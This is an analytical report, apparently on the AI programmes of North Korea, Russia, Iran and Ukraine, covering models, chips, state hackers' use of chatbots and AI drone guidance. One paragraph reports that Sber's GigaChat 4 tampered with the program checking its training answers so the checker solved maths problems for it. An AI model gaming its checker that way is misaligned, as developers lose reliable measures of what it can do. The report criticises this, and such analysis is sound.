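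In a more recent assessment, published in October 2026, Microsoft judged that one North Korean group, which it calls Jade Sleet, now uses AI throughout its routine work. Another group produced more than 100 deceptive documents for specific South Korean targets in August and September, dozens of them within a few minutes. Microsoft thinks this speed makes AI use very likely, according to VOA's *북한 해킹조직, SI 활용 일상화…사이버 공격 고도화 우려*. A simple script could fill names into a template just as quickly, so the speed suggests AI use but doesn't prove it.

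People still run North Korea's hacking operations. Microsoft concluded that AI mainly makes the hackers more efficient at what they already did, according to HeadTopics' *북한 연계 해킹, 가상자산 탈취·방산기술 유출에 AI 활용*. INSS knows of no case in which AI carried out a whole North Korean operation by itself, from the break-in to the theft.

In August 2026 Genians reported that North Korean hackers were also running models on their own machines, where no foreign company could monitor them. No other organisation has confirmed the report, but it is plausible because the hackers could download a suitable open-weight model in a few hours.

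### Where the program stands

| Level of ambition | Best evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | none | far beyond any hardware seen |
| Lagging training | the "our style" banner; some research on training methods | unproven |
| Adaptation | the chatbot; Choi's survey of papers | probable |
| Narrow application | papers that name chips; company reports on hackers; state media on weapons | established in the laboratory and in hacking, unverified in weapons |

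Lagging training is the most uncertain of the four. North Korea could probably afford enough smuggled chips for it, but nobody has found a cluster of them. That is only weak evidence that none exists, because the machines could fit in an ordinary factory building. Choi concludes that North Korea is not yet building models that need huge capital but is skilled at shrinking and modifying open-source ones.

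Kim Sang-bae accepts that North Korea cannot develop leading AI models because it lacks advanced chips, data and electricity, but he argues that the threat is still serious. South Korean strategists had assumed that the North had nuclear weapons but no AI, and that the South could therefore use its technological lead to help deter a nuclear attack. Kim thinks this assumption weakens once Pyongyang adds even modest AI to its existing weapons and hacking units.

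His argument is strongest for hacking. If AI doubled the speed of half the work done by North Korea's 8,400 cyber personnel, the whole job would take 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 of the old time. Output would rise by a third, as if the state had trained another 2,800 people. The state would not have to train a model or build a data centre.

But hacking was already very profitable without AI, since nearly all of the large cryptocurrency thefts of 2022 came before ChatGPT existed. Kim Sang-bae cites the 2026 Binance theft as proof of the country's power in cyberspace, but he does not show that AI made it possible. The military half of his argument relies more on state media. It also holds only if the South gains less from its own AI than the North does, although the South has better chips, more engineers and allies who build frontier models. Cheap drones that pick their own targets could still change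 the early hours of a war, because Seoul is within range of the North's artillery and the South would have little time to use those advantages.

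## What Russia, Iran and Ukraine have built

Russia, Iran and Ukraine have much larger economies than North Korea, more engineers and more contact with foreign researchers, but all three are under severe strain. Russia's economic growth fell from more than 4% in 2024 to about 1% in 2025 while it paid for a war under Western sanctions. Iran was already short of electricity and hard currency when its war with the United States and Israel began in February 2026. Ukraine has fought on its own territory since 2022 and depends on foreign money. Russia trains large models from scratch, Ukraine adapts an American model, and Iran discloses little about where its models come from.

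### Sber's GigaChat

The most ambitious Russian models come from Sber, the country's largest bank. The finance ministry owns half of Sber plus one share, according to a press release from the bank carried by Business Standard, *Sber Unveils Next Generation of GigaChat 4* (2026). On 26 November 2026 Sber published the weights of GigaChat 4, its biggest model, for anyone to use or sell.

GigaChat 4 has 708 billion parameters but uses only about 41 billion for each token, as Antipov (2026), in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*, explains. Many of its layers contain 256 separate blocks, called experts, and the software picks eight of them for each token and adds one that every token shares. Sber planned to pretrain the model on 20 trillion tokens, up from about 11 trillion before. By the usual rule of thumb, pretraining took about

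6 × 41 billion × 20 trillion = 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is two and a half times the training compute of the Korean model A.X K1, a quarter of GPT-4's and a hundredth of Grok 4's. A thousand H100s could supply it in about 140 days.

Experts put the cost of developing GigaChat 4 at 4 billion to 6 billion roubles ($50 million to $75 million at about 80 roubles to the dollar), according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026). Renting 1,000 H100s for 140 days at $2 an hour would cost just under $7 million, so the final run may account for roughly a tenth of the total, as it did at OpenAI and Z.ai. Sber said it ran 1,500 experiments for the previous version, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra (Mitchell, 2026, *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI*). The bank made a profit of about 1.6 trillion roubles in 2024, so one or two days' profit would cover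 the cost of such a model.

### How far GigaChat trails the leaders

Sber compared GigaChat 4 only with other open-weight models. The table adds an American closed model with a similar or better score, as reported by its developer.

| Test | GigaChat 4 | Best open-weight rival Antipov quotes | American closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 81% | none quoted | Claude Opus 4.5, 81%, November 2025 |
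| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks on a command line) | 71% | Mistral 4 Large, 78% | GPT-5.3-Codex, 77%, February 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 24% | DeepSeek 4.1, 43% | GPT-5, 25%, August 2025 |

By these numbers, GigaChat 4 is 9 to 15 months behind the American leaders but still fairly good. But Antipov warns that the scores come from Sber's own testing and need independent checks. The problems in SWE-bench Verified have also been public for years, so a model may have been trained on them.

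Sber's own figures show how much a score can depend on the test conditions. In July, Sber's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* page listed that model at 42.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 13.5% on Terminal-Bench 2. The November comparison lists the same model at 64.7% and 30.3%. The later figures may come from a version that reasons before answering, or from better software around the model. The 22-point difference on SWE-bench Verified is larger than many of the gaps between rival models.

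Outsiders were critical of earlier Russian models. *Import AI 417* (Clark, 2025) found that the open-weight GigaChat models of that time scored well below Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, while the closed versions' scores seemed "wildly high". In January 2025, Dubow (2025) reported that the latest Russian model had reached 80% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, more than a year after American models did. GPT-4 had scored 86% nearly two years earlier. If Sber's new figures are accurate, Russia has narrowed the gap since then.

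According to Sber's press release, GigaChat 4 interfered during training with the program that checked its answers, so that the program solved the mathematics problems for it. Business Standard lists this among the model's accomplishments. Unless engineers notice such behavior in time, training on the resulting rewards can produce a model that is good at defeating the checker but no better at mathematics.

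### Yandex and the meaning of "sovereign"

Sber's main rival is Yandex, the company behind Russia's leading search engine. In September 2026 it released Alice AI Foundation LLM, which it says it trained from scratch without foreign components. According to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» создал с нуля новую большую языковую модель* (2026), the model has 80 billion parameters, uses 3 billion at a time and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. That implies about 3 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, a fifteenth of GigaChat 4's total.

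Yandex has not disclosed the cost, and outside estimates differ by a factor of 27, partly because they count different things. A source at a large cloud company put the main training stage at 150 million to 450 million roubles ($2 million to $6 million). Alexander Gromov of Data Light estimated 500 million to 1 billion roubles, including experiments and failed runs. Valentin Malykh of MWS AI estimated about 4 billion roubles for rented Nvidia systems.

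Yandex published the pretrained model, which had not been trained as an assistant. The company says the model ties with a Qwen model of similar design on competition mathematics and beats much larger open models on factual questions, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» выложил в опенсорс свою новую ИИ-модель, обученную с нуля* (2026). Yandex wrote two of the factual tests itself, because English tests cover little of what Russians ask about. It released the questions, reference answers and method so that others can repeat the comparison.

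In July Sber's president, Herman Gref, had claimed that only his bank had a fully Russian large model and that Yandex merely fine-tuned Qwen. Yandex denied it. The evidence on Yandex's previous model, the closed Alice AI LLM, partly supports Gref. LLM Reference's *Alice AI Models by Yandex*, a catalogue entry, describes a model that started from open-source weights and then went through full pretraining on Yandex's own data. CNews reports that it had three times as many total parameters as the new model and seven times as many active ones, or roughly 240 billion and 21 billion. One of Alibaba's Qwen3 models has 235 billion and 22 billion. The similar sizes suggest that Yandex started from Qwen but don't prove it, and continued pretraining involves much more work than the fine-tuning Gref described.

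The quarrel matters because a law on AI that took effect on 1 September 2026 gives the labels legal meaning. A "national" model may contain foreign parts, including open-source code, while a "sovereign" one must have Russian code, architecture and infrastructure. The government will decide which models qualify but was still drafting the rules in September, according to Vedomosti. On a strict reading, GigaChat 4 might not qualify as sovereign. It uses the arrangement of experts that DeepSeek published for V3, and Antipov reports that it handles long texts with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, though Sber's press release credits Sber's own architecture. Sber suggests running the model on two servers with eight Nvidia H100s each.

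Russian companies seem willing to use foreign models. In the first half of 2026, Yandex's own models processed only 54% of the tokens on its platform for businesses. Qwen processed 21.2%, DeepSeek 13.5% and an open-weight OpenAI model 7.5%, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026), which cites the newspaper Kommersant. Use of Chinese models on the platform had grown more than fivefold in a year because they were cheap and easy to pay for.

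### Russia's chips

Russia bought its first large AI clusters legally. According to immers.cloud, a Russian company that rents out chips, in 2021 Yandex owned three supercomputers with about 3,800 Nvidia A100s and trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 800 of them in 65 days. The A100 preceded the H100 and does about a third as much training arithmetic. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, those 800 chips could have pretrained Yandex's 2026 model, Alice AI Foundation LLM, in under six weeks. That model therefore needed no more compute than Russia had before it invaded Ukraine.

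GigaChat 4 needed more computing power, and smugglers have probably supplied some of Russia's newer chips. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian drug company had shipped 1,111 of Dell's most advanced AI servers to Russia in five months, for about $300 million. Such servers normally hold eight chips each, so this company alone may have shipped nearly 9,000 chips. That many H100s could pretrain GigaChat 4 in 16 days but would take four and a half years to pretrain Grok 4.

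The government's plans would not close that gap. A decree of February 2024 set a target of raising the capacity of Russia's AI supercomputers from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to 1 exaflop in 2030. By the measure used in supercomputer rankings, an exaflop takes about 25,000 H100s, an eighth as many chips as Colossus had in early 2025. The hardware for a cluster the size of Colossus would cost 0.3% of Russia's GDP. The state could pay for it by letting Sber spend freely, but it could not buy 200,000 embargoed chips unnoticed.

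### Iran's national platform

Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, ordered a national AI strategy in 2021. According to Davidi, an analyst who blogs for The Times of Israel, parliament approved a National Artificial Intelligence Document in June 2024 and, in late 2025, four years after the order, a National Artificial Intelligence Organization to carry it out.

Iran's main product is a national AI platform. Work began in October 2024 with Sharif University of Technology, one of the country's best, and officials showed a prototype in March 2025. The platform combines GPU servers, language models and models that also handle images, with applications for different industries, according to Biometric Update. Hamidreza Rabiei, who heads the institute in charge, said that "if the internet is cut off, nothing will happen to the platform", because it runs on Iran's domestic network. Keeping it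 available during a shutdown is a sensible aim, since the government cut off most international traffic during the June 2025 war and again during protests in January 2026.

Officials emphasise that the platform uses no foreign APIs, meaning that it sends no requests to models on foreign computers. Hossein Afshin, the vice-president for science, called this "a major milestone", CISTC's *Iran launches national AI platform, smart pathway* reports. But a developer could download Llama or Qwen, run it in Tehran and truthfully make the same claim. The officials quoted do not name the base models, but other Persian models suggest that the platform may also rely on adapted foreign ones. PersianMind, from researchers at the University of Tehran, adds 10,000 Persian tokens to the vocabulary of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and trains it further on about 2 billion tokens of Persian text, a ten-thousandth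 of what Sber planned for GigaChat 4. Dorna, from the company Part, fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

Iran's hardware is as poorly documented as its models. Afshin also promised a "GPU farm" for training by late September, apparently of 2025, and said the equipment was already in the country. Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September* quotes him as allowing for "a slight delay due to the country's circumstances". He did not say how many chips it would have. Iran's private developers are small. The National (2025) mentions Rakhsh AI, a language model built by a small team of young programmers, and reports that low demand at home is driving specialists abroad.

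Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025) gave March 2026 as the date for the full release, but the war began at the end of February. Outsiders cannot inspect Iran's computing centres, so the physical damage to them is uncertain, but other harm is easier to see. Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists in June 2025, some of them at home, which gives engineers reason to hesitate before working on military AI. In August economic officials warned that the economy's decline could threaten the regime's stability, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2026). In November Donald Trump threatened to resume the bombing after the New Year, Vedomosti reports, and few investors would build a data centre under that threat.

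### Iran's drones and hackers

Iran has done far better with cheap drones. The Shahed-136 carries about 50 kilograms of explosive more than 1,000 kilometres and flies into a target whose coordinates its crew entered before launch. Most estimates of its production cost fall between $20,000 and $50,000. Russia bought the design, built a factory for it and has launched tens of thousands of its own versions at Ukraine. The basic model needs no AI, since it steers by satellite signals and motion sensors.

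Iran was able to build the Shahed drone despite its shortages. Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons parts, examined more than 500 components from Iranian drones captured in Ukraine and found that American companies had made 82% of them. Most were ordinary commercial electronics, which smugglers can buy in small lots from many sellers. Nvidia's H100 AI chip, by contrast, costs as much as a whole Shahed, and few places sell it. Iran has also built drones since its war with Iraq in the 1980s, and it learned of their faults when its allies used them in combat. It could take its time improving them because a slow, simple aircraft stays useful for years.

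Iranian hackers also use existing AI models instead of training their own. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* finds that sanctions and isolation have severely limited Iran's national AI strategy, and that the government gave priority to hacking, propaganda, military systems and repression at home. Its hackers use language models to write deceptive emails and run false online identities. Google caught APT42, a state-backed group, using its Gemini model shortly before the war, according to the Financial Times' *How Iran’s military harnesses ChatGPT*. Google and OpenAI close such accounts, but new ones keep appearing. United Nations investigators reported in 2025 that Iran was using drones and face recognition to catch women who broke the headscarf rules, which, like the hacking, needs only narrow applications of AI.

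### Ukraine's national model

Ukraine decided to build on an existing model rather than train one from scratch. Its Ministry of Digital Transformation and Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, chose Google's open-weight Gemma 3, which already handles about 140 languages, according to RazomUA's *Google's Gemma 3 to serve as the foundation for a Ukrainian LLM*. Kyivstar pays for the work, leads the engineering and will hand the finished model to the state. The project used no public money at this stage, and its managers planned a first test version for spring 2026, according to a government account, Digital State's *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model*. At the end of March, the ministry announced in *Siaivo* (2026) that the model would be called Siaivo, Ukrainian for "radiance", after 136,090 people had voted in the state's mobile app.

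The developers are changing the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, training Gemma further on selected Ukrainian text and writing Ukrainian tests, according to Developing Telecoms' *Ukraine to build national AI model on Google’s Gemma with Kyivstar*. A tokenizer designed mainly for other languages splits Ukrainian words into more tokens. If a text takes twice as many tokens, the model needs about twice as much computing to read it and can fit only half as much text in its memory, so a better tokenizer makes every use of the model cheaper.

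ForkLog's *Ukraine to Develop Sovereign AI Using Google's Gemma Model* reports that Google also supplies the computing, through its cloud service Vertex AI. The partners say sensitive national data will stay in Ukraine, according to Total Telecom. They could do this by training on public text in the cloud and running the finished model in Ukraine. If Washington cut off access to the cloud, Ukraine would keep the weights but need another source of chips to train the next version.

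INSAIT, a research institute in Bulgaria, released a second Ukrainian model, MamayLM 1.0, in coordination with the Ukrainian ministry. It is also built on Gemma 3, has versions with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, and runs on one GPU. INSAIT says the model beats open models up to five times its size on Ukrainian tests, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini in conversations about Ukrainian subjects. These are INSAIT's own results, but they are plausible for such a narrow purpose.

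### AI guidance in drones

Ukraine is better known for its drones. Pilots steer small attack drones by video link, but jamming, hills or buildings often break the link in the last few hundred metres. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets.

Terminal guidance is software that takes over for this last stretch. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, the software finds the same patch of the image in each new frame, and the drone turns to keep it in the centre. This can run on a processor that costs from tens of dollars to a few hundred. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

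The value of guidance depends on its price as well as its accuracy:

cost per hit = (price of drone + price of guidance) ÷ share that hit

The example below assumes a $500 drone and a $100 local guidance module. Imported kits can cost much more. In 2025 the Pentagon paid the company Auterion about $50 million to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits, or about $1,500 each.

| Drone | Share that hit | Cost per hit |
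|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 15% | $3,300 |
| $100 module | 75% | $800 |
| $1,500 kit | 75% | $2,700 |
| $1,500 kit, half the claimed gain | 45% | $4,400 |

If Bondar's figures are right, both kinds of module pay for themselves. If the real gain is half as large, only the cheap one does, unless drones or pilots are scarce. Her figures draw on people in the Ukrainian defence sector, some of whom make or buy the equipment, rather than on a controlled comparison. Units may also send their best pilots to try new drones, which would exaggerate the gain. Both sides also avoid jamming by flying drones that send video through a thin trailing optical fibre instead of by radio.

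AI guidance was still rare on Ukrainian drones in 2025. Bondar reported that about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 were AI-enhanced. Auterion's 33,000 kits would equip less than 1% of the 4 million or so drones Ukraine aimed to make in 2025. The share has probably risen since.

The way Ukraine organises its drone effort may matter more than its software. Hundreds of private firms make drones, and many front-line units buy directly from them. Under a scheme that began in 2024, units earn points for hits they can prove on video and spend the points on new equipment. Officers therefore have little reason to choose a drone that fails, even if its maker is well connected. The videos also become training data. OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers drone footage, had collected 2 million hours by the end of 2024.

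Russia has adapted too, in a more centralised way. In 2024 its defence ministry set up Rubikon, a well-funded drone centre that tests equipment and trains other units. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone called V2U that could search for targets by itself, and Ukrainian officers found a Shahed with a thermal camera. Both drones carried Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots with prices starting at a few hundred dollars. The Shahed, an Iranian design built in a Russian factory, contained this American chip despite sanctions on both countries.

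### The three states side by side

| Level of ambition | Russia | Iran | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | none; the largest known run used a hundredth of Grok 4's compute | none | none |
| Lagging training | GigaChat 4 and Alice AI Foundation LLM | officials claim domestic models but do not name their base | the national project chose adaptation instead |
| Adaptation | common; businesses also use Chinese models unchanged | Persian versions of Llama, and probably the national platform | Siaivo and MamayLM, both from Gemma 3 |
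| Narrow application | drones that search for targets | hacking, propaganda and surveillance; its best drones need no AI | drone guidance and a large archive of combat video |

Lack of money explains why Iran and Ukraine are not at the frontier, and may explain why Russia is not. It does not explain which countries train their own models behind the frontier. GigaChat 4 cost perhaps 0.003% of Russia's GDP, and the same sum would be 0.015% of Iran's and 0.03% of Ukraine's. Ukraine could afford that, but Google gave it a better starting point for free. Russia has more reason to pay for its own model, because it cannot rely on American suppliers and may not want to rely on Chinese ones.

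Russia and Iran differ more in their access to chips. Russian companies could buy Nvidia's best chips until 2022, and they learned to train large models on them. Iran has been under American embargoes for decades, so its engineers had fewer chances to train such models at home, and many of the best gained their experience abroad. Ukraine has few large clusters of its own but can rent computing power from Google.

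General measures of institutions explain little about the differences in these countries' AI development. Russia and Iran have similar corruption scores, 22 and 23, yet only Russia has produced a large model that outsiders can download and examine. Differences between particular organisations explain more. Sber and Yandex are rich companies with millions of customers, and each has an interest in exposing the other's exaggerations, as Gref tried to do. Iran assigned the work to a government programme with no comparably large rival. Ukraine's strength is its many small firms that answer to the soldiers who use their products. This arrangement suits drones but would not produce a 700-billion-parameter model.

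### Why three cases cannot settle the causes

Russia has more money, chips, researchers and large technology firms than Iran, so comparing the two cannot show which advantage mattered. Adding Ukraine does not solve this, because it differs from both in having Western support. The countries also have different military needs. Ukraine has fought along a front of about 1,000 kilometres, where a cheap drone with better aim is valuable every day, while Iran has mostly faced air strikes. Iran's slower use of AI in drones may therefore reflect different needs rather than poor organisation. All three states also have undisclosed military programmes, and a secret computing cluster in any of them would change the table.

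The break-up of Yandex offers a better comparison. In July 2024 its Dutch parent sold the Russian business to Russian investors for about $5.4 billion and kept a small group of projects outside Russia, with around 1,300 employees. The parent renamed itself Nebius and began renting out AI computing, and in September 2025 it signed a contract to supply Microsoft with at least $17.4 billion of computing. Both groups had worked for the same company and used the same methods. Those who stayed in Russia built an 80-billion-parameter model with roughly the compute they could have assembled in 2021, while those who left could order the newest Nvidia chips and borrow against an American customer's contract. The emigrants were not a random sample of Yandex's staff, and renting out computers is a different business from training models. Even so, the difference in what the two groups could build owes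 more to chips and capital than to skill.
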